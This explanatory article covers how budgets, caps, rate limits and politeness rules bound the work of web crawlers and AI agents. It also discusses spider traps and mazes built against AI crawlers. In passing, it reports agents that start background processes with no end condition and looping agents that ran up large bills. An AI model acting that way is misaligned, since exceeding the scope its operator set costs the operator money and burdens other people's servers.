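# Limiting the footprint of autonomous agents with budgets on actions and resources

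## What is an agent's footprint, and what can a budget limit?

An autonomous agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next. Web crawlers, which collect pages for search engines, have worked this way since 1993. AI agents do too, with a language model choosing the actions. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs and pays for it. An agent's footprint is everything it uses or changes while doing its task, including load and costs that fall on people not involved in the task. A budget is an allowance of a counted quantity (actions, tokens, money, time, requests) for a task or a period.

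Operators set budgets because they can't tell in advance how much work an agent will do. An agent told to research a market may read five pages or five hundred, while a program that adds up a thousand figures performs about a thousand additions.

### The loop

The crawler's loop is the simpler one, and *Web Crawling*, a survey by Olston and Najork (2010), describes it. The operator puts some starting addresses in a queue called the frontier. The crawler takes an address from the queue, fetches the page, extracts the links, and adds any it hasn't seen before to the queue. Then it takes the next address. Matthew Gray's World Wide Web Wanderer, which appeared in the spring of 1993, ran on a single machine and collected statistics about the web until 1996.

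An AI agent is built on a language model, which only produces text. To do anything else, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation, such as fetching a page or running a command, and supplies the details. According to *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the model never runs anything on its own. Surrounding software, called the "harness" in the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation and writes either another tool call or a final answer, which ends the loop.

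Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent fixing the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they all pass.

A crawler's loop chooses by a rule that its programmers wrote before the run, so they know every kind of thing it will do but not how much it will do. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, uses "agent" only for systems that work out their course of action during the run, and sums up the contrast as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The operator of an AI agent therefore doesn't know in advance what it will do or how much. A budget limits how much an agent does much more directly than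 it limits what the agent does.

### Why nobody knows the total beforehand

In both loops, the results of one action create further actions. Let *m* be the average number of further actions that each action creates. If *m* is below 1, a run that begins with one action will take 1/(1 − *m*) actions on average: 2 when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. A small error in estimating *m* can therefore cause a large error in the estimated total, and *m* depends on pages or files that the agent has not opened yet. When *m* is above 1, the backlog tends to grow faster than the agent can clear it, and the run may continue until no pages or files are left, which never happens in a spider trap (an endless set of links that a crawler keeps following).

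This arithmetic is only a rough picture of an AI agent, since the model can decide at any point that it has done enough, but measurements show the same unpredictability. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran agents built on eight models through 500 real software problems, four times each. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same problem differed thirtyfold. The models' forecasts of their own consumption correlated with the real figures at 0.39 at best, and were systematically too low. The wording of the task also affects consumption. In the experiments of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cutting a full specification down to a plain description of the problem raised consumption by 29.7%.

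Running times have a long tail too. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of work by the company's coding agent lasted around 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. Those figures date from around the start of 2026, and the tail has probably lengthened since. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, advertises engineering work that lasts for days, with one lead agent coordinating more than a thousand subagents.

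### What to count, and who pays

Actions are the easiest thing to count. For an AI agent, an action usually means one tool call or one round of the agent's loop, but these vary greatly in size. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for developers on Anthropic's platform, shows a run in which a single call to run a script set off ten web searches.

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about four characters or three-quarters of an English word. Providers charge for input tokens, which the model reads, and charge more for output tokens, which it writes. The output can include reasoning tokens that, as OpenAI explains, do not appear in the answer. The same token cap can allow very different amounts of spending, because prices differ so much between models. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, whereas Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists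 $0.10 for a small model, for prompts under 100,000 tokens.

Bai and colleagues found that most of an agent's tokens are input. This is because the model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. If every round adds *t* tokens to the conversation, the model reads *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* rounds, so doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

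A budget set in money covers charges that a token count leaves out. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists additional charges of $10 per thousand web searches and, for agents that the company hosts, $0.08 per hour of running time. That time can continue after the task is finished. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that responded to routine requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending them.

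The operator pays for all of this, and so has a reason to limit it. But when an agent sends requests to someone else's server, the server's owner pays for them. Olston and Najork warn that a fast crawler without safeguards can accidentally carry out a denial-of-service attack, sending so many requests that the server fails for everyone. Agents can also create work for human readers. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) describes agents that help people find benefits they are entitled to, which may bring in more applications, and agents that draft text, which may make the average complaint letter longer. Either way, officials have more to process, and this extra work doesn't appear on the operator's bill.

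No single unit covers an agent's whole footprint, so *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives each run several budgets. The paper was prompted partly by a case in which two agents stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. For every resource *i*, the agent's consumption up to time *t*, *c*ᵢ(*t*), must stay within a budget *b*ᵢ. The run ends as soon as any one budget runs out, even if the others have plenty left. The paper's example allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds and $5 of external cost.

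### Permissions, caps, rates and adaptive budgets

A permission determines whether an agent may do something, but not how many times, so an agent that may fetch web pages can fetch one or a million. The permissions in Anthropic's agent software let the operator approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest.

An operator can set a fixed cap before the run, and the agent stops when it has used it up. Anthropic offers caps on rounds and dollars, and Docker's *Budget*, the manual for another agent tool, adds caps on tokens and working time. Neither product sets a cap by default, which is a strange choice for software meant to run unattended, and Anthropic's own documentation recommends setting a budget for agents in production. The toolkit in AI SDK's *building agents* stops an agent after 20 steps unless the developer changes the limit.

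A rate limit bounds how much an agent may do per unit of time, but not the total. Crawlers had rate limits as early as 1994, when MOMspider restricted how often it sent requests to each site. A crawler limited to one request per second can still make 86,400 requests a day for as long as it runs.

An adaptive budget rises or falls during the run according to a stated rule, such as "ten more searches whenever the last ten turned up something new". If an operator raises the cap by hand when a run stalls, the new cap is still fixed. Rate limits can also be adaptive. Olston and Najork describe crawlers that wait ten times as long as the last page took to download, so each crawler keeps a server busy for at most one-eleventh of the time and sends fewer requests to a slow server.

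### Enforced, advised or merely announced

Any kind of limit can be enforced by software outside the agent or only stated in the text the agent reads. For example, an agent instructed not to delete files can still do so unless software blocks the tool that deletes them.

In Avilla's tutorial, he set a spending cap of $0.10 on an agent writing a market brief. The platform checks the total between requests to the model, so the request that exceeded the cap ran to completion and the agent paused at $0.12. It had made eleven tool calls and written nothing. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83, about eighteen times the original cap.

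Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget. The model sees a running countdown of its remaining tokens and paces itself accordingly. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may exceed the budget to finish something that would be worse to interrupt. But seeing the countdown also gives the agent a chance to write up what it has found, which Avilla's agent did not get.

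An alert notifies someone that spending has reached a certain level, but it doesn't limit spending. Avilla's platform sends an alert when a run hits its cap, after the cap has already paused the agent. Without a cap, an agent that triggers an alert overnight can keep spending until someone wakes up and stops it.

### An agent checks 200 links

A modest job for an agent might be to open each of the 200 links on a website, all to pages on the same site, and report which are broken. Anthropic estimates that an average web page (10 kilobytes) is about 2,500 tokens.

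Suppose first that the agent fetches one page per round and keeps everything it has read in the conversation. The 200 pages, at 2,500 tokens each, come to 500,000 tokens. The harness resends the conversation every round, so the model receives the first page 200 times, the second 199 times and so on, for a total of 2,500 × (200 × 201)/2, or just over 50 million tokens. At Fable 5.2's full input price, that costs about $400. Caching lowers the bill to about $16, because the provider charges a fortieth of the price to reuse text it has already processed. The countdown in Anthropic's advisory budgets counts each page only once, so it would register little more than half a million tokens for the same run. Both token counts are correct, but they differ about a hundredfold, so an operator who sets a token budget needs to know which one the software uses.

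The agent could instead write a short script that fetches all 200 pages and prints a list of results. The table compares the two methods, using rough assumptions of five seconds per round for the slow one and a few thousand tokens for the script and its output.

| Unit | One page per round | One script | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 200 tool calls | 1 tool call | Operator |
| Tokens read | About 50 million | A few thousand | Operator |
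| Money, on Fable 5.2 | About $16 with caching | Under $0.10 | Operator |
| Running time | About 17 minutes | Seconds, or minutes with pauses | Operator |
| Requests to the site | 200 | 200 | Site's owner |
| Data the site sends | 2 megabytes | 2 megabytes | Site's owner |

The script is better for the operator on every measure. It is no better for the site's owner, and may be worse, because it can send all 200 requests at once. If each page takes a fifth of a second to download, waiting ten times that long between requests would prevent the burst and stretch the script's run to a little over seven minutes. A cap of 50 actions would not stop the script, though it would halt the slow method a quarter of the way through.

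It is hard to choose the size of a budget when the amount of work is unknown. An operator can roughly guess what checking 200 links will take. But if the agent must also find a replacement for each broken link, every broken link starts a new search, and nobody knows how many are broken until the agent has checked. A budget that is far too large never stops the agent, while one that is too small runs out before the task is done, leaving the operator with eleven tool calls and no brief.

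A budget's usefulness also depends on how closely the quantity it counts tracks harm. If one of the 200 links cancels an order when the agent opens it, that request counts the same as the others. Anthropic estimated from a sample of nearly a million tool calls that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, and a cap on calls gives those the same weight as opening a file. Counting dangerous actions separately isn't enough either, because *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that some actions do harm only in combination. Rate limits have the same weakness. For example, a limit on how many letters an agent may send to a government office doesn't limit their length. Some researchers have tried to use impact measures to score the change an agent makes to the world and budget that directly, but every other budget counts a stand-in.

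## How does a crawler stop in a link space that never ends?

A crawler that checks a fixed list of 200 links stops at the end of the list, but one that adds every new link to its queue may never finish, because even a small website can have an unlimited number of addresses.

Many sites build a page only when someone requests it. Each month on an events calendar has a "next month" link, and the server will produce a page for March 2090 even if it is empty. Baeza-Yates and Castillo note in *Crawling the Infinite Web* that people can be fairly sure nothing is scheduled 50 years ahead, but an ordinary crawler can't make that inference. They also mention a page that calculates a closer approximation of π with every click.

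Other sites produce new addresses for old pages. Some put a code for the current visit, a session identifier, into every link to follow a visitor from page to page. When the code expires, the server issues another, and the crawler treats every page on the site as new. *The Viúva Negra crawler* (Gomes and Silva, 2007) describes four years of crawling for a Portuguese search engine and web archive. In one crawl of 7 million pages, 27% of the addresses contained session identifiers. The share fell to 3.5% after Gomes and Silva changed the crawler to accept cookies, which let a site recognise a visitor without altering its links.

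Filters multiply addresses even faster. If a shop offers ten filters, such as colour, size and brand, each with five settings plus "off", they can produce 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, addresses, even if the shop sells only 300 products. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Top Crawling Challenges In 2025* (2026), Google's Gary Illyes attributed half of the year's crawling problems to filters. He attributed another 25% to links that trigger an action, such as adding a product to a basket, and 10% to parameters that don't change the page, such as session identifiers.

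Links can also loop. If a folder called "spider" contains a shortcut back to the site's top folder, a crawler can follow it to /spider, /spider/spider and so on, receiving the same page each time. Even the number of sites can be unlimited, since a domain's owner can configure it to accept any name in front of the domain.

In all these cases, a crawler can't tell whether the addresses are useful without fetching some of them, as Google's *Managing crawling of faceted navigation URLs* explains. Illyes said the crawler has to fetch "a large chunk" of them.

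### Spider traps and the limits that stop them

Heydon and Najork's *Mercator* describes a 1999 crawler whose automatic defence against spider traps was to compare the content of pages as well as their addresses. It computed a 64-bit fingerprint of each page and ignored the page's links if it had already stored the same fingerprint. In an eight-day crawl, 8.5% of the documents it fetched were duplicates. The saving was larger than this figure, because links on duplicate pages tend to lead to more duplicates.

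Fingerprints work against session identifiers and looping folders, where the same content keeps coming back. But they need an exact match, so the crawler treats a page that prints the time or rotates its advertisements as new on each visit, and it treats every month of the calendar as new too. The method can also discard real pages. Two sites built from one template may have identical home pages with relative links that lead to different places on each site. The crawler would ignore the links on whichever home page it fetched second.

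Heydon and Najork knew of "no automatic technique" for handling traps whose pages all differ. An operator had to notice that a site was producing a suspicious number of documents, check it, and exclude the whole site by hand, including any real pages. Eleven years later, Olston and Najork still found little published research on detecting traps.

Numerical limits stop a crawl whether or not anyone has identified a trap. The table shows the limits that Gomes and Silva set for a crawl of the Portuguese web in 2005, which collected 10.2 million documents. It also gives examples of what each limit can catch and what it can wrongly cut off.

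| Limit | What it catches | How often the crawl hit it | What it wrongly cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 duplicates per site | Session identifiers, repeated error pages | 1.6% of sites | A shop whose database is down for an hour |
| 5,000 addresses per site | Any endless site | 0.8% of sites | Most of a large library or encyclopedia |
| 5 links from the starting page | Calendars and other long chains | 11.3% of sites | Old articles behind a row of "next page" links |
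| 200 characters per address | Addresses that grow at every step | 1% of addresses | Pages with many search settings in the address |
| 60 seconds per page | Stalled servers | 0.4% of addresses | Pages on slow but genuine sites |
| 2 megabytes per page | Endless files, such as live radio | 0.1% of addresses | Long reports |

Gomes and Silva then visited some of the sites that had hit the limits. All ten that they checked for hitting the duplicate limit contained traps. None of those that they sampled for hitting the depth limit did, so they recommended a higher depth limit for later crawls. Depth is therefore a poor sign of a trap. A depth limit also does little to restrict the total number of pages. If every page links to 50 new ones, five levels hold more than 300 million pages.

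The limit on address length quickly stops a crawler caught in a looping folder. Each trip round the "spider" loop adds seven characters, so the crawler stops after about 25 trips. The same limit never stops a crawler in a calendar, because the address for March 2090 is no longer than the address for March 2027.

Only the cap on addresses per site stops every kind of endless site, and its effect depends on what counts as a site. Blogspot hosts thousands of separate blogs under one domain. A cap on the whole domain would exclude most of them, but a cap on each hostname can be evaded by creating new hostnames. Baeza-Yates and Castillo mention caps per domain, which are harder to evade because registering a domain costs money, but they add that very large domains such as .co.uk might need special rules. A uniform cap also allows a junk site as many addresses as an encyclopedia, which is why a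 later crawler, IRLbot, took each domain's reputation into account.

### How deep do visitors go?

Baeza-Yates and Castillo asked how deep a crawler must go to collect the pages that people look at, rather than trying to recognise traps.

In this model, a visitor is a random surfer. The page where the visit begins is level 0, the pages one click away are level 1, and so on. At each step the surfer moves one level deeper with probability *q*, which is the same at every level, and otherwise stays or turns back.

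In model A, a surfer who turns back goes up one level. Over a long period, moves down from one level to the next must balance moves back up, so each level receives *q*/(1 − *q*) times as many visits as the level above it. If *q* is below 1/2, each level receives fewer visits than the one above, and levels 0 to *k* together receive a share of 1 − (*q*/(1 − *q*))ᵏ⁺¹. With *q* = 0.4, the ratio is 2/3. Levels 0 to 4 then receive 86.8% of visits and levels 0 to 5 receive 91.2%, so a crawler that aims for 90% has to go to level 5.

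In model B, the surfer goes back to the start or is replaced by a new visitor, which has the same effect on the totals. Each level receives *q* times as many visits as the one above, and levels 0 to *k* together receive a fraction 1 − *q*ᵏ⁺¹ of all visits. With *q* = 0.6, that is 87.0% at *k* = 3 and 92.2% at *k* = 4. In model C, the surfer returns to a randomly chosen level among those already visited. This puts more visits at deeper levels, and with *q* = 0.6 the crawler must go to level 7 to cover 90% of visits.

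In model A, no finite depth is enough once *q* reaches 1/2. Above 1/2, the surfer goes down more often than up, gaining an average of 2*q* − 1 levels per click. At *q* = 0.6, the surfer is about 200 levels down after 1,000 clicks and about 2,000 after 10,000. Wherever the crawler stops, the surfer eventually passes that level for good. At exactly 1/2, there is no steady drift and the surfer always returns to the start eventually, but the trips away become so long that the share of time spent in the first *k* levels still shrinks towards zero for any *k*. Model B has no such threshold, because a single step back returns the surfer to the start from any depth. A finite depth is enough even at *q* = 0.9, though the crawler must reach level 21 to cover 90% of visits.

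To test the models, Baeza-Yates and Castillo obtained server logs from 13 sites in the United States, Spain, Italy and Chile. Two were purely blogs, and the rest were educational, commercial, reference and non-profit sites, some with blogs or forums. After they removed the crawlers they could recognise, the logs held about 186,000 visits. In general, three to five clicks from the entry page covered 90% of the pages that people viewed, but the two blogs needed six or seven. Model B fitted better than model C on ten of the sites, and model C fitted the blogs better.

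Unlike the surfer, the real visitors were more likely to go a level deeper the further they had already gone, with the chance rising from 46% on the entry page to 76% at level 15, leaving the blogs aside. Visits were shallow overall because so many people left early, with 53% of the moves from the entry page leading straight out of the site.

PageRank, which scores a page by the links pointing to it, also supported this cut-off. In a crawl of about 3 million Chilean pages from 2004, the first five levels held more than 80% of the total PageRank.

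The test's biggest weakness is that the researchers measured depth from the page where each visit began, while a crawler usually starts from the home page. At one American non-profit, only 1% of visits started at the home page. Someone who arrives from a search engine at a page three levels down and then clicks twice counts as going two levels deep, but a crawler would need to go five levels deep to collect the same pages. Baeza-Yates and Castillo reply that most people enter at the home page or one link from it, with exceptions such as mailing-list archives.

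The sample was also small, as they acknowledge, and it is two decades old. Search engines send people to pages they have already crawled, so shallow crawling may have helped keep visits shallow.

Even so, the logs justified the depth limit in a way that the crawler's own downloads could not, since the five-hundredth month of a calendar is as new to a crawler as the fifth. The logs gave evidence of where visitors found value, which made the fifth level a reasonable place to stop.

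The evidence also applies only to a particular purpose. Gomes and Silva took their limit of five from an earlier version of this research, and that limit cut off ordinary pages on many sites. Their crawler supplied an archive as well as a search engine, and an archive may need to include pages that hardly anyone visits today.

### What would the evidence be for an AI agent?

An AI agent's search also branches. An agent looking for the cause of a bug can open every file that the current file mentions, and an agent researching a market can follow each source to the sources it cites. An operator who caps such a search at 50 rounds is guessing at the number unless someone knows how much useful information an agent would usually find after round 50.

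Records of earlier runs can help set an agent's cap if they show when each run found something that mattered, which is the equivalent of the crawler's visitor logs. For a bug, that could be the round in which the agent first opened the file that the accepted fix changed. For a market report, it could be the search that found the last source the client used. If 90% of those moments came by round 30, a cap of 30 would rest on the same kind of evidence as the crawler's five levels. Anthropic's figures on how long its coding agent works are the wrong basis for a cap because they measure the length of runs, which is like counting the pages a crawler fetched.

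As with the crawler, the judgement of whether an agent's work is valuable has to come from outside the agent, for example from tests, reviewers or customers. New output alone doesn't show that the work is valuable, since an agent in a retry loop can produce a slightly different error message every round.

Collecting this evidence would be harder than reading server logs, because the website visitors had been free to go past level five. Records of agent runs that all stopped at round 30 can't show what round 40 would have found, so some runs would have to continue well past the proposed cap. Agents' tasks also vary more than visits to a website do, so a cap derived from small bug fixes would be a poor guide for market research.

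The models also suggest that how an agent backs out of a dead end may matter as much as the cap. An agent that retreats one step and tries the next lead, like the surfer in model A, could drift further and further from its task. One that regularly returns to the original question, like the surfer in model B, would spend more of its run close to that question. The analogy is limited because a web page ten clicks down is probably unimportant to most visitors, whereas a file ten steps from the bug report may contain the bug.

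### Traps built for AI crawlers

Website owners have set traps on purpose since the 1990s. Heydon and Najork describe some that targeted spammers' crawlers, which collected email addresses, and others that sites built to raise their own search rankings. Gomes and Silva describe owners who put a trap in a folder and told all crawlers to keep out of it, so the trap caught only crawlers that ignored the instruction. Since 2025, owners have used the same method against companies that collect pages to train AI models.

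404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* describes Nepenthes, a program that a pseudonymous programmer released in January 2025. Nepenthes generates pages full of random links that all lead back into Nepenthes. It fills the pages with text from a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what followed the previous words in a sample text. The text looks plausible for a phrase or two and then makes no sense. Nepenthes also sends its pages slowly to keep the crawler waiting.

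Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, announced a milder version in March 2025, AI Labyrinth, which site owners have to switch on. When Cloudflare detects unauthorised crawling, it links the crawler to a series of AI-generated pages instead of blocking it. The Decoder reported that the company generates these pages in advance rather than on request. According to Cloudflare's documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, the links are invisible to people and carry a "nofollow" tag, which marks them as links crawlers shouldn't follow.

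The labyrinth also identifies bots. Cloudflare reasons that no person would go "four links deep into a maze of AI-generated nonsense", so any visitor who does is probably a program. This would be a bad test on an ordinary site, since between 5% and 20% of page views in Baeza-Yates and Castillo's logs were more than four clicks deep. It is much more convincing in the labyrinth because people can't see the links that lead into it.

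Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured how a trap affects a crawler whose only defence is a cap on requests. They built an ordinary site from real text and set up Iocaine, another maze generator from January 2025, with matching page sizes and numbers of links per page. The crawl of the ordinary site ended by itself after 395 requests. In the maze, each request yielded an average of 4.37 new addresses (*m* in the earlier arithmetic), so the queue grew by more than three addresses per request. When the crawler reached its cap of 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still in the queue.

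The result also shows a weakness in Baeza-Yates and Castillo's suggestion that a crawler could decide how deep to go on each site from the ratio of new addresses to ones it had already seen. A maze generates new addresses forever, so a crawler that went deeper when the ratio was high would go deepest in a maze.

In *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) describes a website he built for a fictional company, with a practically endless archive and no limit on how much crawlers could fetch. In five months the site served a billion requests for 969 million different addresses. He attributed 248 million of the requests to the crawler for Alibaba's Qwen models, 151 million to OpenAI's GPTBot, 97 million to Tencent and 63 million to Anthropic's ClaudeBot. If these companies cap the number of pages their crawlers fetch per site, the caps are either very high or easy to get around.

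Silvers suspects the latter. He had spread the archive over many subdomains, such as archives-1991 and archives-2007, and the busiest received about 10 million requests each. He thinks many crawlers treat every subdomain as a separate website. A per-site cap leaves the same gap on Blogspot. Gomes and Silva's crawler would also have treated each subdomain as a separate site, but it would have stopped at 5,000 addresses on each.

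A billion wasted requests is still a small amount for the industry. The Decoder reports, citing Cloudflare, that AI crawlers make more than 50 billion requests a day on Cloudflare's network alone, nearly 1% of its total traffic. Silvers's site received fewer than 7 million a day. Silvers relied on donated computers and network capacity to run the maze. Traffic peaked at about 1,500 requests per second, and Qwen's crawler overwhelmed the server at one point. A slow trap like Nepenthes, or one that serves stored pages as Cloudflare does, should need fewer resources.

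Some of the generated text has reached the archives from which developers build training data. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for output from eight traps and similar tools whose addresses people had shared on Reddit. They found 564 distinct documents from three of them in the crawls of January to June 2026, including 495 from the Nepenthes maze. One Nepenthes page had also entered FineWeb, a published training dataset. Because a trap can generate pages endlessly, such small numbers suggest that Common Crawl's limits or page selection worked well. They don't show how much the traps cost AI companies or whether they have damaged any model, because the companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store.

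## How does a crawler limit the load it puts on other people's servers?

Politeness is a crawler's practice of limiting the load it puts on each server, mainly by limiting how fast it sends requests. A cap of 5,000 addresses per site stops a crawler from following a calendar's links endlessly, but it does little to protect the server if the crawler sends all 5,000 requests within a minute.

The earliest advice came from Koster (1993), a webmaster whose own server received regular visits from robots, as people then called crawlers. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, he pointed out that a robot could fetch hundreds of documents a minute, which was "guaranteed to infuriate the server maintainer". He preferred one document a minute to one a second, and one every five minutes was better still. He admitted that this would slow the crawl but saw no reason for a program to hurry.

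Koster also wanted robot authors to put the robot's name and their own email address in every request, test the robot on their own servers first, and stay reachable while it ran. An author who went away for the weekend was supposed to suspend the robot until Monday. One of his examples of bad behaviour, which looks minor now, was a search tool that fetched 25 documents in under a minute.

### What a site's owner can put in robots.txt

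According to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994, after crawlers overwhelmed his site. It is a plain text file at a fixed address on a site, where a crawler can look for it before fetching anything else. Crawler operators followed the convention informally for nearly three decades before Koster, Illyes and colleagues wrote it up in *RFC 9309* (2022) for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards.

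A robots.txt file consists of groups, each of which names one or more crawlers and lists the paths they may or may not fetch. A crawler follows the group with its own name or, if there isn't one, the group for all other crawlers. If two rules cover the same path, the crawler follows the longer one, so a site owner can block /archive/ and still allow /archive/2026/. Crawlers may fetch any path that no rule covers.

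Koster and colleagues also specified what a crawler may do when it can't get robots.txt. If the server replies with an error code in the 400s, such as 404 for a missing page, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the code is in the 500s, meaning the server itself has failed, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. The code for "too many requests" is 429, so, oddly, the standard as written lets a crawler fetch anything from a server that is busy enough to refuse even the request for robots.txt.

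Crawlers may keep a copy of a site's robots.txt file, normally for up to 24 hours. An owner who uses the file to close part of the site during a surge of traffic could therefore wait a day for crawlers to stop requesting those pages.

The standard has no rule for how fast a crawler may request pages. An owner can shut a crawler out of the archive, but can't limit it to one page a minute. Some owners add a "crawl-delay" line, but it isn't part of the standard and crawlers are free to ignore it.

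Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and an owner who lists a private folder in the file tells everyone where it is. eWeek's *No Bots Allowed!* compared robots.txt to a "no entry" sign in an open doorway and reported that Koster had intended it to work that way.

### One queue per host, and a wait between pages

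A crawler's designers have to set its speed because robots.txt doesn't. A crawler with a single queue of addresses is impolite by default, because most links on a page lead to other pages on the same site. The queue fills with long runs of addresses for one server, and a crawler that downloads many pages in parallel requests them all at once.

Heydon and Najork wrote in 1999 that it was "socially unacceptable" to have several requests open to the same server. Their crawler, Mercator, had hundreds of workers downloading pages in parallel, each with its own queue of addresses. Mercator used the hostname to choose the queue for each address, so all the addresses for one site went to the same worker. Because each worker downloaded one page at a time, Mercator never had two requests open to the same site.

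That design limits how many requests are open, but not how quickly they follow each other. If a server replies in a twentieth of a second, a single worker can send it 20 requests a second. Mercator's designers therefore added a waiting time, and Olston and Najork describe the procedure:

1. New addresses join one main queue. Behind it are smaller queues, typically three for each worker, and each of these holds addresses for only one server.
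2. Every small queue has a time before which no worker may use it. A free worker picks the queue with the earliest time and waits for that time if necessary.
3. The worker downloads one page from that queue and measures how long the download took.
4. If the download took *x* seconds, the worker sets the queue's next time to 10*x* seconds from now.
5. If the queue is now empty, the worker takes addresses from the main queue until it finds a server that has no small queue yet, and gives the empty queue to that server.

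While workers wait to contact one server again, they fetch pages from others, so the waiting need not slow the whole crawl much, although it does slow the crawl of any one large site.

A crawler can use a factor other than 10. *System and method for enforcing politeness while scheduling downloads* (Najork and Heydon, 2001), a patent on Mercator's method, describes another crawler, Scooter, which let its operator set the factor. At a factor of 100, Scooter would account for at most 1% of a server's load. The table shows how long a crawler would take to collect a million pages from a single site under various rules.

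| Rule | Fast server (0.2 seconds per page) | Slow server (2 seconds per page) |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, no wait | 2 days | 23 days |
| Wait 10 times the last download | 25 days | 255 days |
| Wait 100 times the last download | 234 days | 6.4 years |
| One page a minute | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |

Koster's fixed rate takes up ten times as much of the slow server's time as of the fast server's, while the rules based on download time take an equal share of each. Under those rules, the crawler also waits longer when other visitors slow the server down. But the wait depends only on the last download, so one small file that arrives quickly can shorten it even when the server is overloaded.

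A crawler that keeps a separate queue for each site name may also overload a machine that hosts many sites, because it can send requests to that machine from several queues at once. Olston and Najork recommend sorting web addresses into queues by the machine's numeric internet address (IP address) instead, which requires an extra lookup for each new name. IRLbot, the crawler that took domains' reputations into account, enforced a delay for each server as well as for each site.

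### Bursts, refusals and recovery

A fixed gap between requests suits a crawler with months of work ahead of it. It is awkward for a program that needs six files at once and then nothing for a minute, which is how an AI agent often reads a website. The token bucket is a common way to allow such bursts. (These tokens have nothing to do with the ones that language models read and write.)

The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per second until it is full. Each request uses one token and has to wait if the bucket is empty. The program can therefore send at most *b* + *r*·*t* requests in any period of *t* seconds. If *b* is 10 and *r* is 0.5, it can send at most ten requests at once, however long it has been idle, and then one every two seconds, for a maximum of 40 in any minute and 1,810 in any hour.

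A simpler limit of 40 requests per clock minute isn't equivalent to a token bucket. A program could send 40 requests in the last second of one minute and 40 in the first second of the next, for a total of 80 in two seconds. The crawler can use a token bucket to limit its own requests, and the server can use one to decide which requests to refuse.

When a server refuses a request, it usually replies with 429 or with 503, which means the service is temporarily unavailable. The reply can also include how long to wait before trying again. If it doesn't, a polite crawler backs off, typically by doubling its wait after each refusal, from one second to two, then four, and so on. A crawler that does this sends ten requests in the first ten minutes of an outage. One that retries every second sends about 600, which helps keep the server down. Designers usually add some randomness to each wait so that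 crawlers that failed at the same time don't all retry at once.

If many addresses on a hostname return 500, 503 or 429, Google's crawlers slow down for the entire hostname, including the pages that still load, and speed up again as the errors become rarer. Google suggests that owners return these codes on purpose in an emergency, for a few hours or a day or two. Owners who can't do this can request a lower crawl rate, though Google may take several days to act on the request, and it doesn't accept requests for a higher one.

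Internet congestion control also raises a sender's rate slowly and cuts it fast. Under TCP, the protocol that has long carried most web traffic, a sender in its steady state raises its rate by a small fixed step as long as its data gets through, and halves it when data goes missing. The cuts are sharper than the increases because sending too fast can make the connection worse for everybody on it, while a sender that goes too slowly only loses a little time.

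The same rule also divides capacity fairly. Suppose two crawlers send 10 and 2 requests per second to a server that starts refusing requests when the total exceeds 12. While both speed up by equal steps, the gap between their rates stays at 8. When both halve their rates, the gap shrinks to 4, and after two more rounds of refusals it is 1. The crawlers reach nearly equal shares without communicating, but only if both slow down. If one ignores the refusals, it keeps its rate while the other continues halving until it has almost no share left.

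### Google's two limits

Google's crawlers adjust to each site in a similar way. Google's *Optimize your crawl budget* describes a "crawl capacity limit", which restricts the total time a site's server spends holding connections open for Google, based on both the number of parallel connections and how long each one lasts.

As an invented example, suppose Google's limit allows two connections in constant use. A server that needs 0.2 seconds per page then delivers ten pages per second to Google. If it slows to half a second per page, it delivers only four, even before Google changes the limit. Mercator's one-at-a-time rule also reduces the request rate when a server slows down, but it never uses more than one connection, however powerful the server is, while Google's limit can grow with the site.

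Google starts every site with the same cautious crawl limit. This makes sense because a crawler can't know how much load a server can take until it has tried. Starting too low delays Google's crawling, while starting too high could take a small site offline. Google raises the limit if there is demand to crawl more and the site responds consistently and at least as quickly as before. It lowers the limit when the site slows or returns server errors or 429s. A healthy site may still not get more crawling, because Google's own resources are also finite.

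A separate limit is "crawl demand", or how much Google wants to crawl the site. For Google's search crawler, demand depends on how many of the site's addresses Google knows, how popular they are, how good and relevant the pages are, and how often they change. Moving a site to new addresses can raise demand for a while. Google's advertising and shopping crawlers have their own crawl demand.

Google defines a site's "crawl budget" as the set of addresses that it "can and wants to crawl". It treats "can" and "wants" as separate limits, so a page's popularity doesn't justify overloading a weak server, and buying a faster server for pages nobody wants brings little extra crawling.

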